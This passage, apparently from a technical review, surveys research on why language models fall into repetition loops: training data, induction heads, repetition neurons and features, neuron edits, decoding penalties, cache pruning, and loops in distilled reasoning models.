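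Li and colleagues also argue that other remedies work because they penalize repeats in the training text. They tested this on ScaleGrad, an earlier method that trains models to favor words that have not yet appeared in a passage. ScaleGrad lowered rep-2 on Wikipedia from 47.1% to 12.5% when applied to all words, to 17.5% when applied only to repeated words (19% of the total), and to 23.0% when applied to an equal number of random words. Targeting repeats helped, but targeting random words achieved most of the reduction, which the data account does not explain.

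Penalties on repetition also varied in how well they worked. The training method from *Learning to Break the Loop* halved the duplicate 4-grams in the original study but lowered them only from 32.6% to 28.3% in Li and colleagues' tests. Its effect evidently depends on details of the model and training that differed between the two studies.

### Repetition when a model runs out of answers

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found that networks of different sizes repeat themselves to different degrees even when trained on the same text, so the text alone does not determine how much a model repeats itself. They view repetition as the simplest of several fallbacks that a model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue. More capable models, they suggest, fall back on rephrasing what they have already written or inventing plausible facts.

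To force such situations, they wrote 95 prompts that ask for more answers than exist, such as a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They used greedy decoding and classified each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item. Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, invented more and repeated less. Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself, and later checkpoints replaced many of these repeats with correct or invented answers. On average, instruction-tuned models also repeated less and invented more than their base versions.

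Another test used fictitious subjects, so no correct answer existed. For example, one prompt asked for 25 comics by a made-up Japanese artist. None of the models declined to answer. The share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models below one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repeats fell.

All Pythia sizes learned from the same text in the same way, so the differences between them must come from the network. Li and colleagues found a similar trend in Meta's OPT models. The rep-2 of greedy text dropped sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then fell only slightly and was still high at 66 billion.

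It is less clear that models switch to repetition because they are uncertain. Ivgi and colleagues also found that, within a single list, correct answers tend to come first, then invented ones, and finally repeats. They interpret this as a shift to simpler fallbacks as uncertainty grows. But repeats would become more common later in a list even without such a shift. Suppose a model picks each answer at random from 20 plausible ones. The tenth answer repeats an earlier one 37% of the time, and the twenty-fifth 71% of the time. If a larger model picks from 100 plausible answers, the twenty-fifth is a repeat 21% of the time. Greedy decoding does not pick at random, but the example shows that a limited stock of answers could explain why repeats come late in a list, and a larger stock could explain why larger models repeat less.

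A repeated answer also differs from a loop. A list can name blue twice and then continue normally, so these results may not carry over exactly to the looping sentences in the other studies. In practice, the trade-off between repetition and invention may matter more. Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling reduces repetition but increases the share of invented facts, which readers have more trouble noticing.

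### Different networks trained on the same corpus

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) looks for differences between families of models trained on the same text. It starts a model with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token, giving the model only the latest two tokens at each step.

A model that predicts a line break after two line breaks will write line breaks forever once it has written two in a row. Vera Zúñiga calls a token that continues itself in this way a fixed point, and measured how many of 96 random starts end at one. Of 17 openly released models, eight had a dominant fixed point where at least 30% of the starts ended. These eight belong to seven families and learned from five corpora.

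The following models were all trained on the Pile. The last two columns show the most common endpoint and the share of starts that reach it, whether or not they stay there.

| Model | Starts that end at a fixed point | Most common endpoint | Starts that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 46% | line break | 45% |
| RWKV, 430 million | 1% | "time" | 52% |
| Mamba, 370 million | 1% | "first" | 82% |
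| Pythia, 160 million | 43% | line break | 43% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 5% | "side" | 46% |
| RWKV, 169 million | 0% | line break | 47% |
| Mamba, 130 million | 0% | "The" | 57% |

Pythia differs from the others at both sizes by far more than the choice of random starts could explain. The differences also persist with scale. In four Pythia models between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, at least 36% of starts ended at a fixed point, whereas in three GPT-Neo models between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, at most 5% did. GPT-Neo is also a transformer and comes from the same laboratory, so being a transformer does not by itself explain Pythia's behavior. The two families also differ in training schedule, optimizer, data order and tokenizer, any of which might explain the difference.

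GPT-Neo, Mamba and RWKV must also loop under this procedure, even though they have no fixed points. The number of possible token pairs is finite, so by Pakniyat's argument from the first section every start must end in a cycle, and in these models the cycles are longer than one token. The comparison separates one-token loops from all others, but the loops that people notice in greedy text often span whole sentences.

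Vera Zúñiga proposes that the corpus determines which token the trajectories reach and the network determines whether they stay there. The support comes from the Pythia and GPT-Neo series, in which six of the seven models most often end at a line break. The two larger GPT-Neo models reach it in 54% and 59% of starts but hardly ever stay there. But the table above does not fit the first half of the proposal, because models trained on the same corpus have five different endpoints.

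The study also checks the data account in two ways. The first check compares Pythia with a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The share of starts that end at a fixed point barely changed, from 46% to 43%. However, the smaller corpus meant that the second model read its training text about one and a half times, which brought some repetition back. The second check found that in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint was among the 10% of tokens with the highest inflow. But those endpoints are also common tokens, and when Vera Zúñiga compared each with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow was typically below average. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that inflow in itself is not the cause.

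These results come from one independent author and hold only under unusual conditions. According to Vera Zúñiga, placing nine tokens of text before the random pair can move the share of fixed points across most of its range. When the models were given the last 16 tokens, the share fell to zero in four of the six tested. The comparison shows that networks trained on the same corpus can differ in a simple kind of repetition, but nobody has shown that a model with many fixed points also produces more loops in ordinary generated text.

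Li and colleagues' interventions support a stronger causal claim, because they changed the training and observed the result. The interventions show that repeats in the data contribute to loops, but they don't rule out a contribution from the network. All the experiments on sorted text and repetition dropout used GPT-2, so they could not show whether another architecture would produce fewer loops from the same repeats. An experiment that varied both factors would train several architectures on each of the sorted parts, with the same tokenizer and training schedule, and measure duplicate n-grams under greedy decoding and plain sampling. If the architectures differed by the same amount on every part, data and network would contribute separately. If they differed only on the repetitive parts, the difference would come from how each network learns from repetition.

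## What inspection of the network shows about repetition

Li and colleagues reduced looping by hiding repeated words from GPT-2's attention during training, without looking for the parts of the network that do the copying. Other researchers have looked for those parts and tested them by switching them off, strengthening them or reversing their effect.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern: if a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. Take the text "Mira Voss opened the letter. Mira", with each word as one token. Copying the surname requires heads in two layers:

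1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and records which token stands there. The position of "Voss" now carries the information that "Mira" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head searches for positions marked as following "Mira". It finds "Voss" and raises that token's score.

The circuit works even if the name never occurred in the training text. It needs two layers because the second step uses the result of the first. Olsson and colleagues suggest in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this may be why loss scales differently with size in one-layer transformers than in deeper ones. In deeper networks, the heads form in a distinct phase early in training, at about the time the network gets better at using its context.

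Copying improves prediction on ordinary text. Suppose "Voss" follows "Mira" 0.1% of the time overall, but 60% of the time once the full name has appeared in a text. A model that ignores the earlier occurrence gives "Voss" a probability of 0.1%. A model that copies with the right strength gives it 60%, which lowers the loss by 9.2 bits when the surname returns and raises it by 1.3 bits when something else follows. On average, the loss falls by 5 bits per prediction.

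In a loop, the same circuit works on the model's own output. Once a sentence has appeared twice, nearly every token in the third copy has an earlier match, and the token after that match continues the loop. Each further copy supplies more matches. This is a plausible mechanism for the self-reinforcement described in the previous section. It does not explain the first repetition, because an induction head has nothing to copy until some part of the sentence has recurred.

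### Which training text produces these heads

Copying doesn't help a network predict text from a plain 2-gram source. If B follows A with probability 0.1, it does so whether or not the text already contains A B, so an induction head would make the predictions worse. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes an artificial source where copying does help. It is a 2-gram source except that certain trigger tokens are always followed by a fixed partner, as "Avada" is usually followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter. Two-layer transformers can learn the copying circuit from such sequences, whereas plain 2-gram sequences often lack the consistent repeats needed to learn it. If the pairs also change from one text to the next, memorizing them doesn't help, and a network can find them only by looking back at earlier tokens.

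For natural text, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates two quantities. Frequency is how often a text returns to a token A that it has already used. Reliability is how often the token that followed A the first time then follows it again:

reliability = P(A B … A B) / P(A B … A)

The paper starts from the hypothesis that repeated pairs of tokens are essential for induction heads to form. If 30% of the positions in a corpus repeat an earlier token, and 6% of all positions also repeat the token that followed it, the reliability is 20%. Reliability matters for distortion because it is also how strongly a perfect model would copy on average. A network that learned to copy from very reliable text, such as program code, might copy too strongly in a story unless it distinguished code from stories.

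Repeating whole documents in a corpus differs from repeating pairs within a text. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) links memorizing repeated data to damage to the internal structures that Olsson and colleagues described. A network that has memorized a document can predict its next token without copying from earlier text, so duplicates may weaken the training pressure to copy. A corpus with more duplicates therefore does not necessarily produce stronger induction heads and more loops. In Vera Zúñiga's comparison, removing near-duplicates barely changed how often Pythia got stuck on a single token.

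### What starts a loop and what keeps it going

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that a model falls into by itself with loops set up by examples in the prompt. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and generated up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The model with 1.4 billion parameters looped after 82% of 16,000 such openings. For each loop, they then built a second prompt that contained only two copies of the repeated passage. Both prompts led to the same output, so any difference inside the network had to come from the text before it.

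After the natural prompts, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. After the example prompts, the probability started much lower and rose steeply once the passage had appeared twice. Part of this difference follows from the experiment's design, because the model generated the passage from the natural prompt by greedy decoding, so each token was already its top choice there. The example prompt presents the same passage without the text that led up to it.

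To compare the attention heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a mapping from each head's output to token probabilities. They then measured whether the probability was higher for the token that continues the loop or for the most likely token that would break it.

- Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, favored the loop in both conditions. After natural prompts, their contribution jumped only once the text contained two copies.
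- A head in layer 8 favored the loop after natural prompts but opposed it after example prompts. A head in layer 10 did so mainly after example prompts.
- After natural prompts, many other heads contributed a little. After example prompts, most stayed near zero, and a few increasingly favored leaving the loop.

Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the surrounding text leads the model into the first repetitions, which then activate the copying heads. The cause of a loop would then be separate from the mechanism that maintains it. This separation may be clearer in larger networks, since the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both conditions. But the researchers only read the heads' outputs and did not switch any heads off. A head's output can point to a token without later layers using it.

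Top-p sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. One natural prompt was a line offering a free download of a superhero film. At p = 0.2 the model kept repeating a line of this kind, but at p = 0.6 it wrote a sentence about DC Comics instead. The corresponding example prompt produced the same repeated line at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Across all prompts with several copies, loops from natural prompts varied more in wording than loops from examples, which mostly kept theirs. However, a single repetition was enough for an output to be counted, so the count is generous.

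### Neurons and features that track repetition

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed list of values by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons involved in repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text qualified if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, with at least 50 tokens on either side of the point where the repetition began. Some neurons become more active as the repetition continues, which could be only a response to it. But changing their activity also changes the probability of the repeated tokens, which is evidence that they contribute to the repetition.

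The Qwen team's report *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for larger patterns of activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has about 64,000 entries, called features. At most 50 or 100 features are active at a time. To find features connected with endless repetition, the team compared each repeated token's first occurrence with its last. Using the same token both times rules out features that merely respond to particular words.

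They then changed the hidden state h during generation by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α made otherwise normal texts repetitive, while a negative α reduced repetition in texts prone to it. The features involved in harmful repetition were also active when the model repeated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, although the team had expected legitimate repetition to involve different ones. Suppressing these features permanently could therefore damage useful copying.

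The team used the features in reinforcement learning instead. Endless loops are rare in the outputs a model produces during this training, so the reward seldom discourages them. The researchers raised the features to push one output in every group into repetition, then trained the model on the whole group. In models of 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, looping fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that artificial loops are similar enough to spontaneous ones that training against the former also reduces the latter. The effects on other abilities were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions fell from 71.0 to 69.0, while its score on multilingual mathematics rose from 70.1 to 72.4.

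### When editing a few neurons works

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made permanent changes to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. This happened with ordinary sampling (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95).

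The researchers ranked neurons by how much each seemed to support the repeated token. They tried switching off, strengthening or reversing the top candidates, and kept the edits that best reduced looping without harming benchmark scores. The 26-billion-parameter model routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so in that model they switched off experts. They then tested the chosen edits with new random seeds on four reworded prompts and two new ones. As a control, they made five random edits of the same size and type in each model. The last column shows the average looping that remained after those random edits.

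| Model | Edited parts | Loops on prompts used for selection (of 128) | Loops on held-out prompts (of 96) | Held-out loops after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

The edits to E4B and 31B have the best support. In the 26B model, editing random experts worked as well as editing the chosen ones. Random edits lowered the average count in all four models, so some of the improvement may come from any disturbance to the network. In the held-out test, only the four reworded prompts caused loops. The two new prompts, for US states and chemical elements, caused none even before editing, so the test does not show that the edits work on new tasks.

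Reversing one neuron in layer 10 of E2B eliminated all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose that neuron, but on the held-out prompts it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, removing five and creating three. The model also finished its answer in 81 of the 96 cases, down from 90. The two-neuron edit removed more loops, but E2B's lists then included 70% of the correct items, down from 80%.

The experiments on E2B also show why the layers that produce a repeated word can be the wrong place to intervene. At one point in a loop, the model gave the first part of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the neurons in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and switching off attention in layer 14 lowered it almost to zero. But permanently removing the most loop-promoting neurons from a later layer such as 15 made the model settle on a different constellation. The neuron in layer 10 changed the probability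 of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at that point. Lazaridis and colleagues attribute its effect to many small changes over hundreds of tokens. This explanation fits the results but is still an interpretation.

The neuron rankings also changed from one loop to another. Even for loops from the same prompt, their correlation averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. These models do not seem to have one small set of neurons that produces every loop.

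A similar edit of 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced looping answers from 181 to 104 out of 400. It stopped 111 answers from looping but made 34 others loop. Of the 111, 54 still ran to the length limit. Removing a loop does not supply an answer the model lacks, and in longer outputs the two largest Gemma models often kept correcting themselves without end.

### What a repetition penalty does to program code

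A repetition penalty is a simpler remedy that changes the scores of all tokens already in the text. It divides positive scores by a fixed number and multiplies negative scores by it. Suppose the correct next token has already occurred and has a score of 10, while a wrong token that has not occurred has a score of 8. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the correct token's score to 8.7, which is still the higher of the two. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 7.7, so the wrong token becomes more probable than the correct one.

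Lazaridis and colleagues tested this by asking for a long program in Rust, a programming language whose standard commands recur throughout a file. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, E4B passed their check in all 30 attempts. At 1.30 it passed in 8. The other 22 ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, and at least 20 of them contained invented or invalid code, such as "writable!" instead of "writeln!". The same setting changed the refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The 31B model wrote clean code at every setting, perhaps because its scores for correct tokens were further above those for other tokens, although the researchers did not measure this. The edited E4B model also passed all 30 attempts without a penalty.

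This check used only one prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may not be safe for others. The damage at 1.30 is still a clear case of a decoding rule causing a distortion, because the penalty does not distinguish a loop from a command that has to recur, and so makes correct repetition less likely too.

### Deleting the repeated text from memory

While a model writes, it stores the results of its attention calculations for earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that deletes part of this store. It checks for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When these signs persist, it removes the stored states for the repeated passage. It keeps those for the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and some recent text outside the loop.

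Xu and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to cause loops, using greedy decoding and two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B. In one task, the models had to extract facts from news articles in a strict format. In the other, they had to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. The researchers counted an output as a loop if it was highly repetitive and reached at least 2,480 of the permitted 2,500 tokens.

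| Task and model | All states kept | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction, Qwen | 100% | 1.3% |
| Fact extraction, Llama | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated correction, Qwen | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Repeated correction, Llama | 94.7% | 2.3% |

Two established methods for saving memory also discard most of the stored text, but 97% to 100% of their outputs still looped. One keeps the opening and the most recent tokens, and the other keeps tokens that have received much attention. Pruning continually, whether or not a loop had begun, left a loop rate of 79.8%. A shorter memory alone is therefore not enough, and removing the repeated passage at the right time seems to be what matters.

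Xu and colleagues attribute the stability of a loop to the way these models encode position. An attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and on their internal states. If a passage of P tokens repeats and the states repeat with it, the distances and scores are almost the same P tokens later, so the attention pattern recurs. This argument assumes the loop has already formed. LoopGuard intervened an average of 4.8 times per output in one set of tests, which suggests the models often started to loop again after a deletion.

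### What switching off a component can prove

If switching off a component stops a loop, and comparable random changes do not, the component helped to sustain the loop under those conditions, but it may not have started it. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiment, the shared copying heads became most active after the text already contained two copies of the passage. Switching off such a head might stop the loop without showing why the model first repeated the passage.

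The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret, because other components can take over. When Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the three neurons in layer 10 of E2B that most promoted loops, the number of loops fell from 13 to 4, and the remaining loops ended up repeating various constellation names.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the learned probabilities were wrong. The perfect model in the previous section gives another repetition a probability of 95% after two repetitions, because its source contains some very repetitive texts. To do this, it needs some component that detects repetition. Switching that component off could lower the probability to 0.02% and end the model's greedy loops, but each further repeated sentence in a real chant or log file would then take 12 more bits to encode. LoopGuard's results are ambiguous in the same way, because a perfect model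 would also stop predicting repetition if it could no longer detect that the text had repeated itself.

One could test for distortion by measuring log loss on the real repetitive passages proposed in the previous section, with the component on and off. If the loss falls when the component is off, the network was copying too strongly. If it rises, the copying was justified on average, even though the same component sustains loops under greedy decoding. The test would need a base model, which rules out the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models. The benchmarks that Lazaridis and colleagues used to check for side effects can't replace this test because they measure skills such as arithmetic and answering questions. Li and colleagues found that copying helps on average on Wikipedia, but that is little evidence about the rare passages that already resemble a loop.

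## Loops in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before they answer. A loop can start at many points in this text, because the model restates the problem, checks earlier steps and starts again after mistakes. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues note that looping became less severe as models grew and tuning data improved, but returned with reasoning models.

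Many smaller reasoning models learned by distillation. A larger model, the teacher, writes chains of thought, and developers train a smaller model, the student, to predict them token by token. The student minimizes the same log loss as in pretraining, but its target distribution is now the teacher's. This helps researchers because anyone with access to the teacher can run it again and compare its output with the student's.

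### Students that loop more than their teacher

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, limiting each answer to about 30,000 tokens. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The table shows some of the results for greedy decoding.

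| Model | Parameters | Answers that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Under a looser definition that required only ten occurrences of a 10-token run, QwQ's figure would be 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly.

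The gap between how often the student and the teacher loop is evidence of a learning error, which greedy loops alone would not be. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly would have the same most probable token in every context, so it would loop in 4% of its answers, not 30%. This holds only if the student learned from an unselected sample of the teacher's writing, since discarding some answers would change the probabilities the student learns. But if both OpenThinker3 students learned from the same text, selection could not explain why they differ from each other. The evidence is weaker for the R1-Distill models, because the experiment did not include their teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

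On a contest problem about the probability that the last of six two-letter words contains a G, the smallest OpenThinker3 began sensibly and then restated endlessly that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its text where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, while none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained at least one of the ideas needed for a solution, compared with 1 of the student's.

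On another problem, however, the teacher did no better than the student under greedy decoding. The student had already been looping for some time, and when the teacher took over its text, all five continuations got stuck in the same loop. A bad enough context can evidently make the stronger model loop too. These are two chosen examples, and GPT-5 did the judging, so they illustrate the gap but don't show how large it usually is.

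Most models looped more on problems that were hard for them. The exceptions were Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They often found the answer, wrote that they would present it in plain text, and then repeated that statement until they reached the limit. This happens more often on problems they can solve. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has had some additional reinforcement learning, but this made little difference. It looped in 45% of its greedy answers, compared with 43% for Phi-4-reasoning.

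### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues studied how a learning error turns into a loop, using a fuller version of the artificial task from the first section. Each text describes a star-shaped network of points. A start point leads to a central point called the root, and five paths lead away from the root, one of them to the goal. The text lists all the connections, names the start and the goal, and then gives a walk between them. At every point, the walk moves forward with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumps back to the start. The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such texts.

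Jumping back is easy to learn, because the model only has to copy the name of the root. Most forward steps are easy too, since only one connection leads onwards. At the root, however, the model has to work out which of the five connections leads to the goal, several steps away. According to Pipis and colleagues, learning this choice is a problem like parity, which is hard for transformers (see the section on theory).

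Suppose the model can't tell the five exits apart. With q₀ as its probability of jumping back and q₁ to q₅ as its probabilities for the exits, its average loss at the root is

−0.3 × log q₀ − (0.7/5) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅)

At the minimum, the probability of jumping back is q₀ = 0.3 and the probability of each exit is 0.14. As in the simplified version, jumping back is the most probable step, so greedy decoding keeps taking it. With n equally likely exits, this happens whenever the probability of jumping back is above 1/(n + 1), which is 1/6 here.

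Pipis and colleagues call this effect risk aversion, although the network need not represent risk. It follows from log loss and would appear in any learner, whatever its architecture, that minimizes log loss and cannot distinguish the options. In a chain of thought, the hard step might be the next idea in a proof and the easy one a restatement of an earlier result. The effect would also explain why instruction-tuned models often loop less than reasoning models, whose training text contains more restatements and fresh starts.

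The trained transformer behaved much as the calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, only 5.48% of its walks reached the goal, while choosing one exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter paths, the right exit was easier to identify, and the same kind of network reached the goal almost every time without looping. The training walks still contained just as many jumps at each point, so the jumps alone do not cause the loops.

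The step can also be hard because the network is too small. On the short paths, with a larger set of labels for the points, a 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding. A two-layer network returned from the root to the start an average of 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network did so 53 times.

The small networks also overestimated the probability of jumping back, an error that the calculation does not predict. The correct value is 0.3, which the calculation leaves unchanged, but averaged over walks, the two-layer network's estimate was 0.36 and the single-layer network's was 0.53. The large network also overestimated it on the harder task after 1% of its training. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks learn such an easy and common step first, which would fit the evidence from training checkpoints that models learn simple statistics before complicated ones. But these averages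 come from walks that the networks generated themselves, which can contain many more jumps back than the training walks.

### What a higher temperature repairs

Pipis and colleagues say most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. The table shows what this advice can achieve by applying the temperature formula to the probabilities at the root, both for a perfect learner and for one that cannot tell the exits apart.

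| Temperature | Perfect learner takes the right exit | Confused learner takes the right exit | Confused learner jumps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 2% | 90% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature helps the perfect learner and harms the confused one. At temperature 1, the confused learner no longer gets trapped, but it still takes the right exit only one time in seven. At temperature 0.2, it would jump back about nine times before leaving the root. The trained transformer jumped back about six times per walk, so the simple calculation roughly predicts the size of the effect.

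The training walks described so far never enter a wrong path. From them, the transformer learned to go back into the path it had already tried after each return, so even at higher temperatures it reached the goal only about 20% of the time. Real chains of thought do include wrong approaches, so the researchers also trained a model on walks that explore. At the root, these walks jump back with probability 0.3, take the right exit with probability 0.5, and take one of the four wrong exits with total probability 0.2.

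Accuracy now rose with temperature, as it does in many reasoning models. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal in 72% of walks, but the walks averaged 67.4 tokens. A perfect learner reaches the goal nearly every time and averages 24.6 tokens. A model that cannot distinguish the exits picks the right one on 14% of its visits to the root instead of 50%, so it needs many more attempts. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap here, because it hides the loops without correcting the probabilities that cause them.

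The open models showed a similar pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but their answers to the contest problems were still substantially longer than the teacher's. This is consistent with the same explanation but doesn't prove it, because a weaker model might also write more when it makes more calculation errors and has to fix them.

### Small errors that do not change between visits

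Loops also appeared on a version of the task with nothing hard to learn. In this version, the training walk picks one of the five exits at random and follows it to the end. If the goal is not there, the walk returns to the root and picks at random from all five exits again. The correct probability for each exit at the root is 0.2, and the transformer came close, with errors of perhaps 0.05.

Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the exit with the highest probability, so such small errors can determine its path. If the errors changed at random from one visit to the next, the model would take different exits and soon reach the goal. Instead, it reached the goal in only 44% of walks, and it entered its most visited path 11.8 times on average.

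Pipis and colleagues compared the model's probabilities at consecutive visits to the root. The most probable exit was the same in 80% of these pairs, and the second most probable in 60%. If the errors were independent, both figures would be about 20%. The most probable exit might stay the same merely because the text shows that the model took it before. But greedy decoding never takes the second most probable exit, so its persistence must come from the model's probabilities and not just from a tendency to repeat earlier actions.

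The agreement between visits is better evidence of a learning error than the loops are. A perfect learner would have an exact five-way tie at the root, so its greedy walk would depend on how the software breaks ties. If the software always chose the first tied token, the perfect learner would follow the same path forever.

The researchers then changed the training walks slightly. Once the walk has tried an exit, that exit's probability falls by 0.1, which is shared among the untried exits. After the first attempt, the tried exit has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225. That gap is wider than the model's errors. Under greedy decoding, the most probable exit changed on every visit, and the new model never entered the same path twice and always reached the goal. A perfect learner would behave the same way, so the change removes the loops by giving the model a better target, and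 the small errors no longer matter. Pipis and colleagues suggest choosing or shaping the teacher's text so that it contains a new attempt whenever the reasoning returns to an earlier decision.

Raising the temperature works well against these small errors. In the version without the change, almost 99% of walks reached the goal at the higher temperatures, and at temperature 1 the walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 tokens versus 29.9).

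Pipis and colleagues attribute the persistent errors to an inductive bias of transformers, whereas any learner of this kind can spread probability over options it can't distinguish. But they trained only transformers on the task. The list of connections stays the same throughout a walk, so any network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs might make the same small errors on each visit. Training an LSTM or a Mamba model on the same walks would show whether the bias depends on the architecture.

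A third version, with ten exits, combines the two mechanisms. The training walk takes the right exit with probability 0.5 and otherwise one of four wrong ones, each with probability 0.125. Suppose the model cannot tell the exits apart at first and enters a wrong path. When it comes back, it can recognize that exit from the text, and the correct probability of taking it again is 0.125. If it still cannot tell the other nine apart, they share the remaining 0.875 equally, at 0.097 each, so the exit that has just failed is now the most probable. Under greedy decoding, the trained model entered its most visited path 17 times on average and reached the goal in 15% of walks.

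Something similar happened in a real chain of thought. In a problem about eight-digit numbers, the smallest OpenThinker3 derived an impossible value for the last digit, identified the contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. Pipis and colleagues had the model and its teacher continue from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that the teacher escaped it in all 50 attempts and the student in 19. The gap is too large to be explained by the small errors of the second version, and the researchers consider the example closer to the combined version.

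### A few looping texts in the training data

Once a loop has begun, models usually become more confident in continuing it, as described in the section on repetition loops. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this self-reinforcement by adding a tiny share of endless loops to the training walks. In the version with a hard step at the root, 0.1% of the training texts alternated between the start and the root. The model's probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 early in a walk, but in most walks it climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Without the looping texts, the probability did not rise.

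A perfect learner should do the same, for the reason given in that section. An ordinary training walk goes from the start to the root and straight back five times in a row with a probability of only (0.7 × 0.3)⁵, or about 0.0004, so after five of these round trips the text is more likely to be one of the looping 0.1%. The rise is not a second learning error, but it worsens the effect of the first, because the hard step leads the model into a loop and, having trained on the looping texts, the model is then right to predict that the loop will continue. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the looping texts increased returns to the start from 6 to 34 per walk and halved accuracy from 20% to 10%.

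The effect was weaker where the errors were small. Under greedy decoding with 1% looping texts, the average probability of the most visited exit rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. At positive temperatures, the looping texts made little difference, because sampling usually broke the repetition before the model's confidence built up.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, contained a mistake in these artificial experiments. The training program did not hide the padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts to the same length, so the models learned from it too. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models, which changed their findings on how much the models overestimate the probability of jumping back and how strongly looping texts reinforce the small persistent errors. The two main mechanisms remained, and the mistake did not affect the tests on existing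 reasoning models.

### Statement loops and numerical loops

Contest problems may provoke only some kinds of loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish statement loops, in which a model repeats sentences, from numerical loops, in which it repeats digits. They wrote 700 prompts that tend to cause loops. Some are calculations, such as square roots or long division to many decimal places, and others are puzzles that require tracking many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. All of them instruct the model to write down every step. The table shows the share of looping answers for selected models.

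| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
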